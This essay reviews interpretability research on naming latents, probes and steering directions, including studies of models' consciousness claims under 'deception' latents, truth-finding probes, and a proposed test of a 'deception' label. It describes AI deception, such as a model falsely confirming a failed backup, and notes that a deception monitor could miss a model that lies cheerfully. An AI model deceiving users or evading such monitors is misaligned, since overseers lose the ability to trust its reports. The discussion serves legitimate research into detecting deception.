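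Yes-or-no questions are especially risky because steering can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B can detect a concept that researchers added to its activations. The model seemed to succeed, but this bias explained the whole effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a smaller bias. Without steering, the model always answered "no" to absurd questions, and with steering it answered "yes" 12 to 16% of the time at the worst layer. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had detected an added thought than when asked whether it had hands, so the paper concludes that some of the detection is real.

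Finally, a feature that predicts something well is not necessarily useful for controlling it. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes things the model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with this latent appeared to make the model's confidence match its knowledge, but it was inducing hallucinations.

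### Features for deception and claims of consciousness

A contested experiment from 2025 shows how much can depend on a label. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, began with a prompt that tells a model to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Across seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 66 and 100% of the answers described an experience. After control prompts, which asked for a history of Rome or for ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the question, six of the models almost never did. (Claude 4 Opus described an experience in every trial even when they asked it the question alone.)

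Models might claim to be conscious because they are playing a part. To test this, Berg and colleagues used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to pick out latents related to deception and role-play, with labels including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After a self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they raised or lowered two to four of the latents together, with 50 trials for each direction. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the latents lowered and 16% with them raised.

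Berg and colleagues reason that if the models' claims to have experiences were role-play, raising these latents should have produced more such claims. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. They don't conclude that Llama is conscious, and they list several other explanations.

The argument depends on the labels. If we refer to the latents by number, the result is that lowering some of them makes Llama say "yes" to a question about consciousness, which is not evidence about honesty. Some retellings leave this out. The essay *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, in what appears to be a summary of this experiment, describes it as a "lie detector" test which found that models that say they are conscious think they are telling the truth. The experiment changed some latents and recorded the answers, but did not measure what the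 model thought.

Berg and colleagues also checked the labels against a different behaviour, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's average score was 0.44 with the latents lowered and 0.20 with them raised, and it scored higher with them lowered in 28 of 29 categories. This supports a connection with truthfulness and makes a label like "denials of consciousness" too narrow. But we can't tell from this comparison whether lowering the latents made Llama more truthful than usual or raising them made it less so.

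### Rival labels for the same latents

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, propose that the latents may track "compliance with post-training". Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, often teaches the model to deny being conscious. On this view, lowering the latents puts the model into a different state, in which it comes to believe that it is conscious, rather than uncovering a hidden belief.

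Berg and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. Post-training also teaches models to avoid violent, sexual and other harmful content, but changing the latents had little or no effect on that behavior. Developers train assistants to give true answers too, so if the latents represented compliance in general, raising them should have improved TruthfulQA scores. Denials of consciousness could still depend on some narrower part of post-training.

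Llama's answers suggest another label for the latents. With the latents raised, Llama wrote that its words were "a fabrication of awareness" and that it was a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". These statements deny awareness, but they are also about deception. The latents may simply make Llama write about pretence, much as the bridge latent made Claude write about the bridge. If so, Llama would probably describe its own awareness as an illusion, and it might also repeat more falsehoods on TruthfulQA.

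"Role-play" is ambiguous. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) distinguish several theories that use the term and find that it is often unclear what the theories predict. In one, everything a chatbot says is role-play, including both claims and denials of experience. In another, post-training makes a model favour one character, the assistant, among the many it learned to imitate. Lowering a role-play latent might then weaken the assistant character, and the model might answer as a more human character instead. Berg and colleagues' prediction that more role-play means more claims of experience follows only if the assistant's denials are not part of the role.

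| What the latents might represent | Why lowering them would produce more claims of experience | Fit with TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by the model | The model stops hiding what it takes to be true | Good |
| Compliance with post-training | The model stops giving a trained disclaimer | Poor, unless the label is narrower |
| Talk of pretence and illusion | The model stops describing itself as an imitation | Good |
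| Playing the assistant | A more human character answers | Unclear |

After the control prompts, Llama made no claims of experience, whether the latents were raised or lowered. Berg and colleagues infer that the effect is specific to self-referential processing, but a general push towards "yes" could produce the same pattern. The self-referential prompt may matter only because it brings the model close enough to "yes" for a push to change its answer. In the main experiment, the odds of an affirmation were 0.16/0.84 ≈ 0.19 with the latents raised and 0.96/0.04 = 24 with them lowered, so lowering them rather than raising them multiplied the odds by about 126. If the odds after a control prompt were one in 100,000 with the latents raised, the same multiplication would give about one in 800 with them lowered, and 50 trials would usually contain no affirmation.

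A forthcoming follow-up has a better control. According to *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey that grew out of a talk by Berg, he and two Google researchers let two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talk freely. When they raised latents related to sincerity, the copies began to describe themselves as conscious. Raising latents for sycophancy or agreeableness had no such effect, which counts against sycophancy as the whole explanation and shows that not all steering produces these claims. But the label "sincerity" needs the same scrutiny as "deception", because a latent for heartfelt writing would probably also steer two chatbots towards talk of their inner lives.

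### Sincere answers and accurate ones

Kaiser and Enderby tried to measure whether models' denials of consciousness are truthful. They trained classifiers on the activations of Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models, using questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples they told the model always to answer "yes" or always to answer "no", so a classifier had to learn something other than which answer the model was about to give. They then ran the classifiers on about 50 questions about consciousness. When the questions were about the model itself, Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23, and the best type of classifier gave 0.21. So they found no sign that the model was hiding a different belief.

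The classifier's output also needs a label, and "belief" is a generous one. On questions about senses such as touch and smell, which Llama 3.1 70B doesn't have, the classifier's average was 0.55. One possible reason is that the model misunderstood the questions, since other models in the study sometimes took "you" to mean the user in their written reasoning. The classifier may still track what the model takes to be true, but if it reflects such misunderstandings, its results on consciousness are only as good as the model's understanding of the question. Two other types of classifier were less reliable. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B always answer "yes", the output of one of these rose from about 0.15 to 0.77 along with the answers. Kaiser and Enderby also didn't use the self-referential prompt. Berg and colleagues got denials without it too, so the two studies' results conflict less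 than their conclusions do.

Even if "deception" is the right label, the affirmations might be sincere and wrong. Models learn to write from people, who nearly always describe themselves as conscious. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could copy this habit without representing it as a performance, in which case no deception latent would be involved. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, thinks this is what happens.

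Šekrst treats a model's statement about itself as evidence for what it says only if the statement is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it reports. Šekrst counted phrases in training data to see where denials of consciousness come from. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a large collection of text from before chatbots were common. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection and well over 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to turn the model OLMo 2 into an assistant. That assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 trials, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

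Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the counts may not carry over to Llama 70B, but the second condition applies to steering experiments at any scale. Šekrst gives the example of Kim and colleagues (2026), who computed a direction by subtracting the activations for denials of consciousness from those for affirmations. Adding it makes a model claim consciousness, as one would expect, because it is a direction for making that claim. This shows that the report depends on something inside the model that leads to it, but not that it depends on an experience.

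### Adapters named after the Big Five

With an SAE, researchers find a direction first and name it afterwards. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, started with the names. For each of the Big Five they wrote a short description of someone high or low on the trait, and trained adapters to make a language model behave that way. An adapter is a set of changes $\Delta W$ to a model's weights $W$, which researchers can add in any amount:

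$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W$$

Here $s$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in steering. A larger $s$ gives more of the trait, a negative $s$ gives less, and adding two adapters gives roughly the sum of their effects. These results held in six models from three families, and moderate values of $s$ did little damage to the models' other abilities.

In Llama 3.1 8B, where Baines and colleagues tested the adapters most thoroughly, every adapter shifted its own trait more than the others, but none shifted only its own. Some of this is probably due to the training itself, because a control adapter trained from instructions not to vary on any of the five traits also changed the model. It changed how often Llama apologized for a mistake it hadn't made by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Without the control, someone could easily have attributed the agreeableness adapter's whole effect on apologies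 to agreeableness.

Other effects show that a familiar name can mislead. Lowering agreeableness made Llama *more* willing to carry out harmful requests. A reader who takes agreeableness to mean doing what people ask would expect the reverse. But the description used in training mentioned both compliance, which favors carrying out a harmful request, and altruism, which favors refusing it. Lowering neuroticism worked more as expected, reducing the frustration that Gemma 3 27B expresses when it can't solve a problem.

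Successful adapters don't show that models have the Big Five as traits of their own. Training can probably produce an adapter for many traits someone can describe, such as fondness for nautical metaphors. So Baines and colleagues also looked for factors without choosing the traits in advance. They ran 2,500 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users with 25 kinds of personality and 100 kinds of problem. After each conversation, they gave the model 72 two-choice questions. A factor analysis with an oblique rotation gave four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.87, and the factors partly replicated in other models.

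These factors describe differences between conversations with a single model, so they are not an AI counterpart of the Big Five, which come from differences between people. They are closer to the day-to-day changes that Borkenau and Ostendorf measured in 22 people. A conversation may score high on initiative because the simulated user was passive, and the 72 questions limit which factors could appear.

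Baines and colleagues then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, which a psychologist can't do. The first raised the model's score on that factor, while the second had a weaker and less specific effect. Both made the model less cautious. If caution depended on initiative, one would expect the two adapters to move it in opposite directions, so the drop in caution more likely comes from the training they share.

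Components taken from activations are no easier to name. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to directions for many character traits in three models. The first component was similar in all three, with correlations above 0.81, and ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. However, "agreeable to antagonistic" fitted better in Llama, and "regulated to reactive" fitted better in the other two. In every model, one end had traits that developers want in an assistant and the other had traits they discourage. "Approved to disapproved" would therefore cover all three, just as "good to bad" covered the component Edwards found in people's descriptions of themselves.

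### From one effect to a general claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often make claims that need a different kind of evidence from the kind they have. They use Judea Pearl's three-level ladder of causation and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
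|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this request. Which change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked for this request |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. A label that predicts when a latent is active is first-level evidence, however high its score. An ablation is second-level evidence, and supports a claim only about the removal method and prompts tested. It doesn't show that the feature is *the* mechanism for refusal, or that removing it will have the same effect on a new kind of request.

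Joshi and colleagues say that pinning down a feature's meaning requires evidence from the third level, and that such claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a network, where we can test some counterfactuals by rerunning the same request with different activations. We can find out what Llama would have answered if latent 5 had been lower, but not what it would have answered if Llama had been more honest, unless we already know that lowering latent 5 makes it more honest.

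Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that turns activations into a written explanation and the explanation back into activations. A researcher can edit the explanation, convert both versions to activations and steer the model with the difference. If the output changes as the edit would suggest, that supports the wording of the explanation as well as the steering direction. This support is not conclusive, because the system both writes and reads the explanations and could come to use a word differently from human readers.

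Joshi and colleagues describe what remains open after any set of experiments as an equivalence class, meaning all the hypotheses that those experiments can't tell apart. More experiments of the same kind don't help, just as repeatedly looking at two iron filings and weighing them won't reveal which one is magnetized, though testing them with a magnet will. In their example from language models, a method learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respect. If the texts that differ in sentiment always differ in topic too, the method can find a direction that reliably changes both, and more data of this kind can't settle whether to call it sentiment or topic. A cheerful and a gloomy review of the same film would begin to separate the two.

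## What could fix the meaning of a factor or feature

Comparing a cheerful and a gloomy review of the same film helps only if researchers already suspect that a direction stands for sentiment or topic. They can instead start from a meaning, such as truth. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so researchers can search a network's activations for a direction with this logical structure. The search itself might then justify calling the result "truth".

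### A search for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was not given any correct answers.

They turn each yes-or-no question $q$, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts. One, $x^+$, ends in "Yes", and the other, $x^-$, ends in "No". They record the model's activations on both texts and subtract the average of each group, so that the search doesn't simply find the last word. A small classifier, or probe, then turns the adjusted activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1:

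$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction they are looking for, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average over all questions of

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the numbers is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, which rate both texts as probably true, give 1.13. The probe's answer to the question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$.

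Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Misleading examples in the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80% on the same model. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

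They expected few other features to be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property might be having an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two terms of the loss and the probe's answer are then

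$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$\min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + (1 - (1 - h))\right] = h$$

The loss can't be lower than zero, yet this probe's answers depend only on the number of letters.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could produce these outputs. The letter-counting probe would work only if some direction in the activations combined the letter count with the last word, with high values for questions that have an even count and end in "Yes" and for those that have an odd count and end in "No". Computing this would do little to help a language model predict text.

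But Farquhar and colleagues found directions almost as strange in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it perfectly separated the texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and CCS classified the texts by Alice's opinion instead of by the review's sentiment.

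PCA on the differences between the paired activations failed in much the same ways, although it doesn't use the consistency conditions. On the original tasks it was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of the success therefore came from the pairs, which the researchers had constructed to differ in truth, rather than from the logical structure in the loss.

Researchers could add more logical constraints, such as requiring that "A and B" is never more probable than A. This would rule out the letter count, but probably not Alice's beliefs. Representing what many kinds of people believe helps a model predict what they write, and their beliefs are often about as consistent as the model's own. Burns has suggested that there will be few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the beliefs of different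 political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, researchers would need a criterion other than consistency to choose from it.

Later methods have the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for consistent labels, each of which helps a model predict the others. The method did no better than guessing in a test designed to be impossible, where the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, most methods found political leaning instead. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

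They also included political value judgments, which have no factual answer. Ideally, a method would give probabilities near 0 or 1 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for these judgments. The second term of the CCS loss works against this, because it is always lower for a definite answer than for a probability of 0.5.

Even with the right concept, we may have more than one direction to name. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that predicts whether a feature is present from one that changes it. Suppose the activations are $(1 + n,\, n)$ for a true statement and $(n,\, n)$ for a false one, where $n$ varies from text to text. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so $(1, -1)$ is the best direction for reading truth. But to change the activations from false to true, we have to add $(1, 0)$.

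Consistency is still useful for rejecting candidates. A probe that rates both "Cats are mammals" and its negation as true is not tracking truth. But passing a consistency test can't show that a direction represents truth, because directions that represent many other properties also pass.

### What a feature is about

Philosophers have long asked what makes a mental or physical state about one thing rather than another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers use "feature" both for a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, and for its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Research on vehicles can examine whether a network stores information in single neurons or in directions, while research on content can examine whether it represents facts about the world or only patterns in words.

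Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of vehicles. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating any of these as the only correct level, and researchers might likewise use one decomposition to control a model and another to detect deception. On this view, the fact that SAEs of different sizes find different features isn't a problem. But choosing vehicles for a purpose doesn't determine their content. A latent might work well for controlling a model whether it represents cats or cat-shaped things.

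*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies W. V. Quine's classic argument about content to AI. A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" and "temporal stage of a rabbit" fit the observation equally well. More observations don't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts.

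A text about Alcatraz can settle whether a latent means "Golden Gate Bridge" or "San Francisco landmarks", but no picture can settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since any picture that contains a rabbit also contains its parts. The linguist could ask how many gavagai there are, since three rabbits have far more than three parts. Quine answers that the linguist can keep the odd translation by also changing the translation of the words for numbers and sameness, much as we can rotate the loadings of a factor analysis without changing the fit if we adjust the factors to match. Researchers can usually ignore alternatives like this, because they expect the network to do the same thing whether a latent means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

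Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a more practical version of the problem. A concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, but its meaning also includes its relations to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have four legs. Researchers identify a network's concepts from examples, which cover only part of an extension, so many different concepts can fit the same examples.

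Network Dissection compares units with a fixed list of labelled concepts. If the right concept isn't on the list, the method can only return the best of the wrong ones. Räz connects this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best available explanation may be false because nobody has thought of the true one. People can instead look at the image regions that activate a unit, which removes the need for a list, but they can also miss the right concept. For example, they may see a plane where the network detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

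Unlike Quine's rabbit parts, this alternative is easy to test: researchers can use pictures of metal tubes that aren't planes. Räz's remedies are also practical. One is to check whether several independent methods point to the same concept, although the methods are less independent if the same person interprets all their results. Another is to create artificial images with labels for both the animals the network has to recognize and intermediate concepts such as body parts and textures. Researchers would then know more about what there was to find, as Thurstone did with his boxes.

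### Causes, functions and surroundings

Theories of content try to explain which facts determine what a state represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two main ideas in them, information and use. According to the first, a state represents what it carries information about, so neurons that fire when there is an edge represent edges. Causal theories emphasize what typically causes the state, and teleological theories emphasize what it responded to while the system was evolving or learning. According to the second idea, a state leads to processing and behaviour, and it represents whatever they are directed at.

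AI researchers already collect both kinds of evidence. The texts that activate a latent show what information it carries, and steering shows something about how the model uses it. Pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge also activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which counts against the label "the phrase 'Golden Gate Bridge'".

The latent also responds to some other bridges. If it represents whatever activates it, those responses are correct and the label is too narrow. To treat them as errors, we need a theory that allows a state to misrepresent. A teleological theory can count them as errors if responding to the Golden Gate Bridge helped Claude predict text during training and the other responses were a side effect. The evidence for this would have to come from Claude's training, not from that of the SAE, which rewarded only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

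Chalmers notes that few philosophers expect either information or use alone to fix meaning. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Combining the two requires a rule for cases where they disagree, such as a latent that makes a model write about reputation but has no clear pattern in its inputs.

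Many philosophers also think content depends on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid. Suppose engineers on both planets train the same network on the same texts. The two networks would have the same activations and latents, and steering experiments would give the same results, yet on Putnam's view the networks would represent different liquids. One response is to describe only the content they share, such as "the clear liquid around here". This is enough for most purposes, but a researcher who wants to say which liquid a network represents has to look outside the network.

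### Concepts, claims and goals

Labels for latents are usually nouns or short phrases, which can hide what kind of content they describe. Chalmers points out that a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough to explain behaviour, because a model that represents a war might believe it is happening, want it to happen, or be considering what would follow if it did.

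Some latents may not stand for concepts. Anthropic found one in Claude that is active when Claude flatters the user, and labelled it "sycophancy". But a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, just as a child can be shy without knowing the word, so the latent may instead reflect a tendency in Claude's behaviour. Other latents may correspond to whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or to attitudes such as uncertainty.

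To recover propositions, researchers have to find out how a network combines concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name with its country, and together the three could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method works only for kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance. SAEs don't require that choice, but they produce a list of active features without showing how the features fit together.

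### Meaning as a place in a network

All these accounts assign content to one feature at a time. According to holism, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends holism as the view of meaning that language models suggest. The models place words with similar meanings close together. A word can have the same nearest neighbours in two models that use different coordinates, and Grindrod holds that these relations are what capture meaning. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the distances between words, so this account avoids the rotation problem.

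SAEs seem to suggest a different view, in which the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader". Grindrod replies by imagining that we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a common stock of them, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, rebuilding activations from latents doesn't show that the latents are parts of meaning.

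The features also don't look like such parts. Four features of a small model stood out for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. They responded to forms of "grow", words that end in "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The first covers almost the whole meaning, so the others add little. Grindrod concludes that features belong in the network of similarities alongside words, not on a more basic level. This part of the argument is less secure than the analogy because it relies on feature labels, many of which were generated automatically.

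Relations among words may not be enough to fix their meaning either. In the example with four questionnaire items, we can swap talkative and sociable with hard-working and tidy without changing the table of correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations which factor is sociability and which is orderliness. A real language is much less symmetrical, and perhaps only one assignment of meanings fits it well. But to check this, we would need to know what some of the words refer to.

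### Construct validity

Naming a personality factor means saying which property of people it measures. This differs slightly from naming a latent that represents something, such as a bridge, because a person's extraversion doesn't represent anything. If Claude's sycophancy latent reflects a tendency, naming it likewise means saying which property of Claude it measures.

Psychologists discuss such names under the heading of construct validity. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct, such as intelligence or anxiety, gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations among the construct, other constructs and things one can observe. This resembles holism, but the links to observations help connect the names to the world. In the questionnaire example, we could record how many parties people attend and how often they lose their keys. If one factor predicts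 party attendance and the other predicts lost keys, swapping the names would change what we expect to observe.

The most important kinds of evidence are convergent evidence, which shows that a measure is related to what it should be related to, and discriminant evidence, which shows that it is unrelated to what it should be distinct from. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should agree with other measures of anxiety, but not much with a vocabulary test.

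Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes this approach for AI benchmarks. He prefers it to Borsboom's causal account, under which the construct must exist and cause the scores. His reason is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. He also considers an account by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. This account leaves open whether the construct exists, but it gives little help in saying what reasoning is.

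Freiesleben proposes that researchers describe how a construct relates to tasks and to other constructs before they build a benchmark for it. For reasoning, he starts with a theory of human abilities that connects it to tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Two separate benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. Reasoning scores combined from several tasks should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

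The last prediction would probably fail for AI models whatever the benchmarks measured. In Epoch AI's data, even benchmarks of different kinds correlated strongly. If reasoning and emotional intelligence each load 0.85 on general capability and have nothing else in common, they still correlate at about 0.72. A fairer test would compare models of similar general capability, or remove the effect of general capability first.

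When results contradict the network, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Some studies, for example, suggest that language models can be very good at reasoning while having poor working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are still developing ways to validate benchmarks. But he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changing for AI. Changing the theory also changes what "reasoning" means, so researchers could keep any label by revising the network often enough. Results can count against the label only if researchers state their expectations before seeing them.

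### Testing a "deception" label

The same method works for a feature. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the obvious label for the feature the search found is "Alice's opinion". They mention that the feature might instead only detect whether the word at the end of the text matches the one in the sentence about Alice. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" would help distinguish between these two interpretations because it removes the matching word.

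Suppose researchers label an SAE latent "deception" because it activates on a collection of lies. Many lies are also made up, contradict what the user believes or have an unpleasant tone, so the latent might represent any of these properties instead. Each of the four situations in the table should activate the latent under only one of the labels.

| What the model does | Deception | Fiction | Contradiction of the user | Negative tone |
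|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfully agrees that a backup worked, although the log in its prompt shows that it failed | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Writes a happy story about a talking dog, as the user asked | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Kindly tells a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia that it is Canberra | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Truthfully confirms to a user that a favourite café has closed | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

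The first row provides convergent evidence for "deception", and the others provide discriminant evidence. Each row needs many examples with different subjects and wording, or the latent could pass the test by responding to mentions of backups rather than to deception.

Steering can test the same labels. If the latent represents deception and the model uses it to deceive, lowering it should make the model admit that the backup failed, without affecting the dog story or the news about the café. If it represents contradiction of the user, lowering it might make the model leave the mistake about Sydney uncorrected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating such predictions in advance, including what should stay the same. Its example of a misleading effect comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops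 the birds' song immediately, but permanent damage to that region disrupts the song only for a while. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other regions.

Even a latent that passes the test in every row has been compared with only three rivals, so van Fraassen's argument still applies. The latent might represent deception as a *topic*, in which case an honest account of a famous fraud should activate it. It might also represent false statements in general, including sincere mistakes. To test this second possibility, researchers need cases where the model outputs a false statement that it represents as true, so they need some evidence of what it represents as true. One label then depends on another, as Cronbach and Meehl would expect. The "deception" latents from the experiment on claims of consciousness would be good candidates for all these tests.

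### Labels as handles

Testing every label this way would take a lot of work, and some purposes don't require it. On a deflationary view, a label is a hypothesis or convenient shorthand, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a claim about what the factor or feature means.

Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover concepts that researchers don't already have in mind, which fits this view. They distinguish this from acting on known concepts, which SAEs have done poorly. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than classifiers based on the original activations. This makes sense, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. In another evaluation, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent.

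Sometimes researchers can't name the concept in advance, as when they want to learn what makes people click on news headlines. A sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of candidate latents, and they can look for ones that predict clicks. Suppose they find one labeled "surprise". They can have people mark new headlines as surprising or not, and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. This test doesn't use the latent again, so surprise may still predict clicks even if the label was wrong and the latent actually represents question marks.

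A label needs more support when people continue to rely on the latent itself. If a company uses a "deception" latent to monitor its models, it matters whether the latent will respond to kinds of deception that weren't in the examples. A deflationist would be right that the company needs only a reliable correlation, whatever the latent represents, as long as the model and its tasks stay the same. When they change, the company has to predict whether the correlation will hold. If the latent actually represents negative tone, it would miss a model that has learned to lie in a cheerful tone.

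### Does the argument prove too much?

One could object that these doubts apply to every name in science. No observation has logically forced physicists to accept electrons. Quine's argument was originally about ordinary words, so if underdetermination rules out calling a latent "deception", it seems to rule out calling an animal a "rabbit" too.

The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that naming a variable "tree" in a hand-written model doesn't guarantee that it tracks trees, any more than finding a neuron that seems to respond to trees does. Its example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The diagram's mathematics doesn't depend on the names that make it seem easy to understand. The same equations could describe how the season, room temperature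 and exercise affect someone's sleep and productivity. The essay calls such names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language LISP.

One reader replied that the title goes too far, because a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one with 5,000. A small model can be easier to interpret, but someone still has to connect its parts to the world.

Underdetermination alone is no reason to reject a label, because every label is underdetermined. A label is open to doubt when nobody has ruled out a rival that predicts something different. Scientific terms differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. Physicists have measured the charge and mass of the electron in many independent ways, and a rival account would have to explain all the results. A label that a language model wrote after reading 40 passages has far less evidence to support it, and someone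 may be able to think of a serious rival in a minute.

If the variable called "tree" does track trees, that is because someone recorded where the trees were, or connected the program to a camera and checked its output. Without that work, the equations would be the same, but the name would be a guess.
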